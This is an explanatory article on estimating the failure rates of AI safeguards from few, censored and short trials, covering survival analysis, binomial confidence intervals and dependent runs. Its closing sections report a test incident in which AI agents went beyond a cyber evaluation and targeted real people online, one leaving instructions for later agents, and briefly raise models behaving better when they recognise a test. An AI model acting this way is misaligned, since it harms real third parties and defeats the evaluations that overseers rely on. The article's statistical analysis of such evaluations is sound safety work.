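# Estimating the failure rate of a safety intervention from few, incomplete and short trials

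## Failure rates, follow-up and censoring

The failure rate of a safety intervention is how often the harm happens despite the intervention. Engineers estimate failure rates for fuel pumps and memory chips, medical statisticians do it for drugs, and people who evaluate AI systems now have to do it for filters, monitors and other safeguards. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the methods to nineteenth-century insurers who had to price policies on ships and lives. These methods exist because many of the things being tested have not failed by the time the test ends.

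For example, a team might run an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) ten times with a safeguard switched on. Two runs fail, four stop early before any failure, and four finish successfully. The team then has to estimate how safe the agent is with the safeguard on.

### The ten runs

The numbers below are invented. Each run has a limit of 40 hours and ends at its first failure, if it has one.

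| Hours observed | Number of runs | How observation ended | Exposure (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Stopped early, no failure | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | Failure | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | Stopped early, no failure | 20 |
| 18 | 1 | Stopped early, no failure | 18 |
| 25 | 1 | Failure | 25 |
| 40 | 4 | Reached the limit, no failure | 160 |
| **Total** | **10** | **2 failures** | **232** |

Each run is a *trial*: one subject, device or AI test episode observed under the intervention. A *failure*, or event, is the outcome the intervention is meant to prevent, and someone has to define it before seeing the data. NIST leaves the definition to the reliability engineer and the customer, and applies the same statistics whether the failure is a catastrophe or a machine setting that has drifted slightly out of specification. The same ten transcripts of an AI agent might contain two failures if a failure is a *completed*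 forbidden action and seven if it is an *attempted* one, so an evaluator who picks the definition after reading them can largely choose the failure count.

*Follow-up* is how long a trial is observed after the intervention begins. *Exposure* is the total amount observed across all trials, here 232 hours. For other interventions, the natural unit might be attempts or miles.

"Failure rate" has two meanings, which people mix up. One is the probability of failure per trial, which lies between 0 and 1 and only makes sense with a length attached, such as the probability that a run fails within 40 hours. The other is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Two failures in 232 hours come to 0.0086 per hour, or one per 116 hours. The same rate is 1.4 per week, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

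NIST reserves the terms "failure rate" and "hazard rate" for things that fail once and leave the test. A machine that is repaired and restarted can fail many times, so it has a different measure, the rate of occurrence of failures. "Failure rate" is the right term for the ten runs, because each one ends at its first failure.

### Survival and hazard

The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a trial's failure time T is later than t, meaning that no failure has occurred by time t. It starts at 1 and never increases. The probability of failure by time t is 1 − S(t), so the agent's 40-hour failure probability is 1 − S(40).

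The *hazard* h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among trials that have not yet failed. Formally, it is the probability that a trial fails between t and t + d, given that it has lasted until t, divided by d, in the limit as d approaches zero. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which may be 45 miles per hour at one instant and different the next. If 100 devices are still working at the start of a 720-hour month and 3 fail during it, a rough estimate of the average hazard that month is 3 / (100 × 720), or about 0.00004 per hour. This estimate excludes devices that failed before the month began.

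Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the *cumulative hazard* H(t), and the two functions are tied together by

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The exponential comes from multiplying the probabilities of getting through many short stretches of time without failing. For a trial that is still going, the probability for a stretch of length d is about 1 − h(t)d. To reach time t, the trial has to get through every stretch before it, and the product of these probabilities approaches exp(−H(t)) as the stretches get shorter.

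Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.02 per hour. Over 40 hours the cumulative hazard is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8. The failure probability is 1 − exp(−0.8), or 55%, rather than 80%, because a run that has already failed cannot fail again. Over 100 hours the cumulative hazard is 2, which is too large to be a probability, and the failure probability is 86%. For small values the two are nearly equal (a cumulative hazard of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.00995), which is probably why confusing them often goes unnoticed.

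Hazards can change over time. In one of NIST's examples, a fuel pump's hazard rises with wear, and its cumulative hazard after t hours of use is H = (t/8,000)^1.5. A pump used for 800 hours a year has run for 4,000 hours after five years, so H = 0.5^1.5 = 0.354, and about 30% of pumps will have failed, compared with 3% after one year. Assuming a constant hazard based on the first year alone would predict only about 15% after five years.

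### Kinds of censoring

The failure time of the run that stopped at 18 hours is known only to be more than 18 hours. The run is *right-censored*, meaning that observation ended before a failure was seen. The four runs that reached the limit are also right-censored, at 40 hours. In all, the evaluator has only a lower bound for eight of the ten failure times.

A failure time is *left-censored* when we know only that the failure happened before a certain time. For example, an auditor might first open the logs at hour 5 and find that the agent has already broken its rules, but be unable to tell when. A failure time is *interval-censored* when we know only that the failure happened between two checks. An auditor who checks every eight hours might find the agent behaving at hour 16 and misbehaving at hour 24, with no record of when it failed in between. NIST calls interval-censored data "readout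 data", and it is common wherever checking is expensive.

Engineers also classify censoring by what ends the test. A Type I test ends after a preset time, and a Type II test ends after a preset number of failures. Type II has the advantage that the planner knows beforehand how many failure times the test will yield, but NIST notes that managers rarely accept a test with no end date. With only a 40-hour limit, the agent's evaluation would be Type I. Because four runs stopped at various earlier times, its data are a mixture, which NIST calls multicensored.

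Censoring differs from *truncation*. A censored trial is in the data set, so the analyst can see that part of its information is missing, whereas a truncated trial is left out entirely and the evaluator may not know that it existed. For example, if logging starts only after the first hour and runs that fail before then leave no record, the remaining data will make the agent look safer than it is. A database of only reported incidents has the opposite defect, because it omits the runs in which nothing happened.

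A *competing event* ends a trial by making the failure impossible, as when an operator permanently shuts the agent down at hour 10. In drug trials, the standard example is death from another cause. Whether to treat a shutdown as a competing event or as censoring depends on the question. It should be treated as a competing event when estimating how often failures will happen in a deployment that has the same shutdowns. Censoring is relevant when the question is what the agent would have done if left running, which is harder to answer.

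### Two obvious summaries, both wrong

The simplest estimate of the failure probability from the ten runs is 2/10, or 20%. This counts the four interrupted runs as safe, but the run that stopped after 3 hours provides no evidence about the remaining 37. If all four had continued to the limit, there could have been between two and six failures in total, so 20% is the lowest possible result. The proportion also depends on when the team stops watching. If they had ended every run at hour 5, the result for the same agent and safeguard would have been 0/10.

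Drug trials have the same problem on a larger scale. By far the most common way to report the risk of a side effect is to divide the number of patients who had it by the total number of patients. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this fraction estimates the probability that the event both happens and is observed. The paper summarizes a comparison of the simple fraction with an estimator that allows for censoring and competing events, covering 17 randomized trials and 186 types of adverse event. The average difference was under 5%, but at worst the simple fraction understated the risk by a factor of three. The simple fraction is therefore often tolerable, but the size of its error depended mainly on how much censoring there was and how many competing events. Four in ten of the agent's runs stopped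 early, so there is little reason to expect a small error in its evaluation.

The other obvious summary drops the interrupted runs, because nobody knows how they would have ended, and gives a failure rate of 2/6, or 33%. This discards 41 hours in which the agent ran without failing. It also makes failures more likely to be kept in the data than successes, because a run that fails at hour 6 only has to avoid interruption for six hours, while a run that never fails has to avoid it for all forty. *DeepSurv*, a paper on a neural network for survival data, likewise notes that standard regression methods typically discard right-censored cases and can be biased as a result.

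More runs would not correct either error. Suppose failures and interruptions occur independently, each at a constant rate of 0.02 per hour. The true probability of failure within 40 hours is 55%. As the number of runs grows, failures divided by all runs approaches 40%, which is too low, and failures divided by uninterrupted runs approaches 66%, which is too high.

A sound estimate must count each interrupted run for exactly the hours it lasted. Dividing failures by total exposure time does this, but Rufibach and colleagues note that the result estimates a hazard, so converting it to a probability requires an assumption about how the hazard changes over time. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the probability of no failure by time t, from censored data without assuming a shape for the hazard.

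### What an interval means

Any single figure from ten runs will be rough, so a competent evaluator also reports a range, usually a 95% *confidence interval*. These intervals are easy to misread.

If the team repeated its whole evaluation a thousand times, with ten fresh runs each time, and computed a 95% confidence interval from each set of runs, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the procedure works as intended. The share of intervals that contain the true value is the procedure's *coverage*. Jerzy Neyman, the Polish statistician who devised confidence intervals, insisted that coverage is a property of the long series of intervals, not of any single one.

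Once the team has calculated its interval, the true failure probability is either inside it or not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists as a common fallacy the claim that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside the calculated interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found this mistake widespread even among highly educated people with long experience. The 95% also doesn't apply to the next study's result. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two equally precise studies measure the same quantity under ideal conditions, the 95% interval from one has only an 83% chance of containing the estimate from the other.

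Their more important caution for safety work is that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is true, including unstated ones, such as that the analyst did not try several analyses and report the most favorable. An interval computed from 2/10 as though all ten runs had finished would account for chance variation in the sample of runs, but not for the four runs that stopped before finishing.

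A 95% Bayesian *credible interval* contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the model and a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible value was before the data came in. Suppose all ten runs had finished, with two failures. An evaluator who began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would get a 95% credible interval of roughly 6% to 52%. A colleague who began with good reason to think failures were rare would get a lower interval from the same runs. Their disagreement matters quite a lot with ten runs, though it would hardly matter with ten thousand, so both should report their priors.

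### Four difficulties

The ten runs contain four separate difficulties, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

There are few trials and even fewer failures. According to NIST, the precision of a failure-rate estimate improves with the square root of the number of failures, and neither testing many units nor running a long test makes up for having few failures. Its handbook gives the example that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail carries more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. This is true of relative precision, but in absolute terms the larger test is far more reassuring because it shows that failures are rare, even if it cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from five in a thousand. Still, a more effective intervention produces fewer failures from which to estimate its failure rate.

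The four interrupted runs are cases of *incomplete observation*. Whether they bias the estimate depends on why they stopped. A power cut causes little or no bias, but if an operator stopped a run because the agent was starting to look erratic, the censoring is *informative*, meaning that its timing is related to the risk of failure, and standard estimates will be biased.

*Early stopping* concerns the evaluation as a whole. Every evaluation has a *stopping rule*, stated or not, that determines when it ends. The same table of ten runs supports different conclusions if the team planned ten all along than if it planned twenty and quit after ten because the results looked good enough.

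The trials also had *short follow-up*. No run lasted longer than 40 hours, and a deployed agent might work for months. There are no direct data beyond 40 hours, so estimating the probability of failure over a month of use requires an assumption about the hazard after that point. The fuel pumps, of which 3% failed in the first year and 30% within five, show how much the estimate can depend on that assumption.

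## Confidence intervals from a handful of complete trials

The easiest case is one in which every trial runs its full course. Suppose nobody had interrupted the agent, so that all ten runs either failed or reached 40 hours, and there were still two failures. The evaluator has k = 2 failures in n = 10 trials and wants to know p, the probability that a run fails within 40 hours. If p is the same for every run and no run affects another, the number of failures follows the *binomial distribution*. The probability of exactly k failures is

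C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. All the intervals below come from this formula or from an approximation to it. (If the trials come in related groups, such as several attempts at the same task, the intervals will usually be too narrow.)

### The textbook interval

Most introductory courses teach the *Wald interval*,

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

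where p̂ = k/n is the observed proportion of failures. The 1.96 appears because 95% of a normal, bell-shaped distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. For two failures in ten, the formula gives 20% plus or minus 25 points, or −5% to 45%. The negative probability is a warning sign, though most people would just cut the interval off at zero and carry on.

With no failures, p̂ is 0, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether there were ten clean runs or only one. The formula goes wrong because it estimates the variability of the results from the results themselves, and identical results have no variability. A safeguard that fails in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of producing ten clean runs (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so about a third of the teams that tested it with ten runs and used this formula would report a failure rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

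More trials do not always make a Wald interval more reliable. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the interval contains the true probability. When that probability is 0.5%, a 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from evaluations with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of the total. The extra trial moves their upper limit from very slightly above 0.5% to very slightly below it, so these intervals now miss the true probability and give false reassurance.

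Brown and colleagues collected warnings about small samples from 11 popular textbooks. The typical warning allows the Wald interval if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. Nobody can check this condition, because p is unknown, and meeting it doesn't guarantee adequate coverage. With 40 trials and a true probability of 50%, both products are 20, but the coverage is only 91.9%.

### When nothing fails

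A clean record needs no approximation. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound p on the failure probability is 25.9%. If the true probability were 25.9%, ten runs in a row would be free of failures only 5% of the time, and even less often if it were higher. The bound is *one-sided* because it limits the failure probability only from above.

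Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read a report of zero complications, or when a procedure has not yet led to a disaster in their own practice.

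| Trials, all without failure | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The rule is always too pessimistic, by a lot at five trials and by almost nothing at 100. Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula takes one line on a calculator, so there is little reason to use the rule.

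A team can also use the formula to plan how many runs it needs. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails in less than 1% of runs, it needs 299 runs without a failure, and for less than 0.1% it needs 2,995. If the plan allows for one failure, supporting the 1% claim takes 473 runs. These numbers are discouraging when each run takes 40 hours, and I know of no statistical method that would reduce them using failure-free runs alone.

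Some reports give a higher upper bound for the same failure-free trials because they use a two-sided 95% interval. This allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives 30.8% for ten runs. *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives the corresponding shortcut as 3.69/n. Readers should therefore check that two safeguards' upper bounds are of the same kind before comparing them.

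*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes two other weaknesses of the rule of three. The rule loses its simplicity as soon as there is a failure, so people comparing two safeguards may use different methods for them if only one has a clean record. The rule's pessimism also compounds when someone combines several bounds. Suppose a process can fail at either of two steps, and separate tests of 100 trials each find no failures at either step. Each step has a bound of 3%, and adding them gives 6% for the whole process. But if each step really failed 3% of the time, the chance of two clean records would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the 6% figure is far more cautious than a 95% bound needs to be. Treating the two clean records together gives a 95% bound of about 3% for the sum of the two failure rates.

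### Intervals when there are some failures

With two failures in ten, the evaluator needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* extends the reasoning used for a clean record. Its upper limit is the value of p at which two or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the value at which two or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. In general, the limits solve

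P(k or more failures) = 0.025 for the lower limit,

P(k or fewer failures) = 0.025 for the upper limit.

For two failures in ten trials, the solutions are 2.5% and 55.6%. Software computes them as percentiles of the *beta distribution*, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). With no failures, the lower limit is 0.

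The *Wilson interval*, which the American statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, keeps the bell curve but repairs the mistake in the Wald interval. For each candidate value of p, it asks whether the observed proportion lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, and it calculates the standard deviation from the candidate p instead of from p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

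[k + z²/2 ± z√n × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))] / (n + z²),

with z = 1.96 and z² = 3.84. For two in ten, the middle of the interval is (2 + 1.92)/13.84, or 28.3%, and the half-width is 22.7 points, so the interval runs from 5.7% to 51.0%. The middle lies above the observed 20% because the formula pulls the estimate toward one half, with a pull that weakens as n grows. The interval does not collapse when there are no failures, and it never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

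The limits of a Bayesian credible interval also come from a beta distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, they are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The *Jeffreys prior*, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). Statisticians call both priors noninformative because neither is supposed to reflect a belief about p.

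| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 failures in 10 | 2 failures in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −4.8% to 44.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 30.8% | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 27.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28.5% | 6.0% to 51.8% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 21.7% | 4.4% to 50.3% |

For two failures in ten trials, all the methods except Wald give roughly the same interval for the safeguard's failure rate, from about 5% to 50%. They agree less when there are no failures, where the two supposedly neutral priors give upper limits of 28.5% and 21.7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that noninformative priors can give conflicting results in this case, and recommends building real information into the prior instead.

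An evaluator who assumes nothing about the four runs that actually stopped early must allow for two to six failures. The interval then runs from the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for two failures to the upper limit for six, or 2.5% to 87.8%, which is so wide that it is nearly useless.

### The dispute over exact intervals

Statisticians often call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact" because it is calculated from the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation. The word does not refer to the coverage, which is at least 95% for every possible p and usually higher.

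Suppose the true failure probability is 1% and the team makes ten runs. There will be no failures 90.4% of the time and exactly one failure 9.1% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains 1% in both cases, so its coverage is 99.6%. The Wilson interval for one failure in ten starts at 1.8%, so it contains 1% only when there are no failures, and its coverage is 90.4%. No adjustment to the limits could make the coverage exactly 95%, because the number of failures is a whole number and the interval for each number either contains 1% or doesn't.

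Agresti and Coull argued that practitioners should stop treating the exact interval as the gold standard. They averaged the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all values of p from 0 to 1:

| Trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

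The extra coverage of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval makes it wider. For two failures in ten trials, it is 53 percentage points wide, compared with 45 for the Wilson interval. Agresti and Coull think that most people read "95%" as a statement about average performance, and that a shorter interval that is right about 95% of the time serves them better than a longer one guaranteed to be right at least 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues similarly call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless somebody insists on that guarantee, and they recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for 40 or fewer trials.

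I think this advice is right for most purposes but needs care with safeguards. An average over all values of p gives a failure probability of 60% as much weight as one of 1%, and nobody deploys a safeguard that fails 60% of the time. The Wilson interval has its worst coverage when p is close to zero, as it should be for a good safeguard. Agresti and Coull found that coverage drops to 83.5% with ten trials when p is 1.8%, and to 83.8% with 100 trials when p is 0.2%. They note that these dips affect only a small part of the range. With ten trials, coverage is below 90% for about 2% of all possible values of p, but the safeguard's true failure rate could be one of those values.

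These misses are fairly harmless, though, because they make the safeguard look worse than it is. They occur when a safeguard with a very low failure rate happens to fail at least once in the trials, which puts the whole interval above the true rate.

False reassurance is the more serious error, and it happens when the upper limit is too low. After ten clean runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 21.3% by the Wilson method and 25.9% by the exact method. But a safeguard that fails slightly more than 21.3% of the time will produce ten clean runs about 9% of the time, nearly double the nominal 5%. Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys interval's upper limit is also too low for a clean record. Their modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson limit instead, which raises the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for ten runs from 21.7% to 30.8%. They also point out that the skewness of the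 binomial distribution can matter more for one-sided limits than for two-sided ones, so rankings of two-sided intervals may not apply to one-sided limits.

An evaluator who wants to claim that a failure probability is *below* some threshold should therefore use the exact bound. For error bars on a chart, Wilson or beta intervals are suitable and shorter. The *mid-P interval* is a compromise that works like Clopper–Pearson but counts only half the probability of the observed result. Agresti and Coull consider it a reasonable choice when p may be very close to 0 or 1. For ten clean runs, its two-sided upper limit is 25.9%, which is the solution of ½(1 − p)^10 = 2.5%, or equivalently (1 − p)^10 = 5%.

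A manager who enters 25.9% into a budget as the expected failure rate has mistaken a confidence bound for a best guess, and the same would be true of any other bound the evaluator picked. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and warns that deliberately conservative figures can backfire in later calculations of this kind.

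### Small evaluations of language models

People who test AI systems have recently been having the same argument. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using the Wald interval and its relatives in evaluations of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve, which justifies the Wald interval when there are thousands of questions. But many tests of advanced abilities are small because good questions are expensive to write. One mathematics competition that evaluators use has only 15 questions.

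Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods by simulation, where the true answer is known. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each value they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They repeated this process five times and measured the coverage of each method's intervals.

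The Wald interval's coverage was too low at every sample size. Even at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. This is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull calculated in 1998. The *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much their average varies, also did badly. If all ten trials succeed, every resample is also ten successes, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson and beta intervals came close to their stated coverage even with few questions, and Clopper–Pearson was again too wide. The recommended choice is a Wilson interval or a beta interval with a uniform prior.

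The simulation favored the beta interval. It drew true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which the method assumes as its prior, so the interval's average coverage was bound to be right. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also generated data from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior. The beta intervals were then too wide, though the problem faded fairly quickly with more data. Fixing the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% gave much the same results as before. But 95% accuracy means a 5% failure probability, and a safeguard might have to fail far less often than that, so the older calculations near p = 0 are the better guide for rare failures.

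Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the Wald interval works when its assumptions hold, but they refuse to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because the answer depends on the case. Their better argument is that the alternatives are easy to use. The beta interval takes a few lines of code and does no worse than Wald in large samples, so a tester seems to gain nothing by sticking with Wald.

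The paper finds the same problem in real data. On a 20-question test of software tool use and on the 15-question mathematics competition, Wald error bars have zero width for some models and extend past the possible range for others.

Bootstrap error bars are still in use. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives error bars from 1,000 resamplings of its tasks and runs. The Wilson formula would not work here, because the estimate comes from a fitted curve rather than a simple proportion. The simulations therefore don't show that AISI's bars are too short, but they give some reason to suspect it, since AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to determine the upper end.

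### Three in ten and six in ten

AISI has also published much simpler numbers, from testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack called The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

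These results measure a capability rather than a safeguard. AISI directed the model to carry out the attack and counted how often it succeeded. The arithmetic is the same, but k is now the number of completed attacks and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

| Method (95%, two-sided) | Earlier checkpoint, 3 of 10 | Later checkpoint, 6 of 10 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% | 26% to 65% |
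| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 60% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 61% |

The later checkpoint's completion rate was double the earlier one's, but its Clopper–Pearson interval contains about two-thirds of the earlier checkpoint's interval. Both results are easily consistent with a true completion probability of 45%.

Two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the checkpoints is statistically clear, so it is better to examine the difference directly. Fisher's exact test shows that if the checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would divide the successes at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 12 percentage points in the earlier checkpoint's favor to 60 in the later one's.

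With uniform priors, the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models gives a 90% probability that the later checkpoint has the higher completion probability. This seems more encouraging than the 37% from Fisher's test, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Fisher's test is also cautious. The 90% covers any improvement, however small, so it isn't 90% confidence that the completion rate doubled.

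There are other reasons to believe that the later checkpoint is stronger. AISI reports that the later checkpoint completed a second test environment in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also describes the later version as much stronger in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Overall, the evidence for an improvement is decent, but the size of the improvement is still very uncertain, and the two counts alone would be weak evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier checkpoint, but their intervals are equally wide, so the tie is poor evidence that the two are equally capable.

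Both probabilities also depend on a limit, like the agent's 40 hours. AISI gave each attempt in the April test a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and seven attempts in ten did not succeed within it. AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. The test environment also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Another hundred attempts in the same environment would narrow the intervals to about 20 percentage points, but they wouldn't show whether the model could attack such a system.

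## Dependent trials and undetected failures

A team that sees no failures in 300 runs and claims a failure rate below 1% is assuming that the runs are independent, that they have the same failure rate as real use, and that someone notices every failure. The second assumption is doubtful if, for example, a model recognizes a test and behaves better in it. The zero-failure formula gives 1% whether or not these assumptions hold. The effects of dependence and missed failures can at least be quantified, and either can make the bound several times too low.

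### Fifty actions in one run

Suppose the team counts actions instead of runs. The agent takes 50 actions in each of ten runs without a failure. If the 500 actions were independent, they would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate per action. But the actions in a run share a task, instructions and history, so an agent that has misread its instructions at action 5 is probably still misreading them at action 6.

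The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how much more alike two actions are when they come from the same run. It is 0 if they are no more alike than actions from different runs, and 1 if every action in a run has the same outcome. With m actions per run, the correlation multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate (the square of its standard deviation) by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

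The variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of correlated items. Each action is paired with the m − 1 other actions in its run, and each pairing adds ρ times the variance of a single action. For m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 actions carry about as much information as 500/10.8 ≈ 46 independent ones.

Longer runs would barely raise the effective number, which can't exceed the number of runs divided by ρ (50 here). Spreading the same 500 actions over 20 runs of 25 would raise it from 46 to 86.

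Putting 46 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.6% to 6.3%. This bound is rough because the design effect describes variance, while the chance of seeing no failures depends on how failures cluster. If about a quarter of runs are bad, and the agent fails on about a quarter of its actions in those runs, a full calculation gives a bound of 6.5%. If failure rates instead vary smoothly between runs, following a beta distribution, the same ρ gives a bound of 2.7%.

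The team also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no failures to cluster. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a standard method for grouped data, the *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for every pair of results in the same group. Each term is the product of the two results' deviations from the average, so when nothing fails, every term is zero and the interval collapses, as the Wald interval does. They also simulated less extreme cases with grouped questions, such as several about one reading passage. In small data sets, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval reached its stated coverage. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

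Counting runs is simpler because it doesn't require guessing ρ for the actions. Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 25.9% on the probability that a run contains a failure. This bound is much weaker than 0.6%, but the team's evidence supports it.

Runs can also come in groups. Suppose the ten runs with two failures were five tasks attempted twice each, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. The design effect is 1.5, so the ten runs are equivalent to 6.7 independent runs, and the Wilson interval widens from 5.7%–51.0% to about 4.4%–57.5%.

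### One model from a training method

Sometimes the intervention is a training method, such as a way of teaching models to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a developer uses the method to train one model, runs that model 300 times and sees no failures. This supports an upper bound of 1% on that model's failure rate. But training again with a different random seed or data order would produce a different model, so the 300 runs provide very little evidence about the failure rate across models the method could produce.

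Suppose a model counts as bad if it fails in more than 1% of runs, and good otherwise. The developer has trained one model, and it is good. With n = 1, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the share of bad models of 1 − 0.05, or 95%. To show that the method produces bad models less than 10% of the time, the developer would need to train 29 models and find all of them good. That may be affordable for small models, but is unlikely to be for the largest ones.

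This matters only if the claim extends beyond the model that the developer tested and will deploy, as when the developer cites the result for the next version or another company adopts the method because of it.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

A real evaluation shows how much the unit matters. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times on seven AI models, using two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no real-world harm from them.

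The 19 unsanctioned actions were not independent. AISI says that they were "not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Dividing 19 by the 122 runs gives 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run, but the 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.24 for that rate assumes independence. AISI does not report the total number of actions, so an analyst cannot calculate the proportion that were unsanctioned.

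Later experiments support this. Anthropic, which developed the agent's underlying model, Claude Mythos 5, replayed the transcript of the most serious run many times from chosen points. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in only 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the targets were real. Unsanctioned actions that follow the first therefore add little information about how often such behavior begins.

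The run is also a safer unit than the action because it leaves less to the analyst's judgment. Two analysts could reasonably split the same episode into 12 actions or 40, but they have less room to differ on whether a run contains any unsanctioned action. However, counting runs treats a run with one minor lapse the same as a run with a sustained attack, so severity needs a separate description.

Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent and so provide less information than 122 independent runs would. AISI found that one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents discovered and used. Some runs also shared a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope.

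The 8.2% also mixes different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

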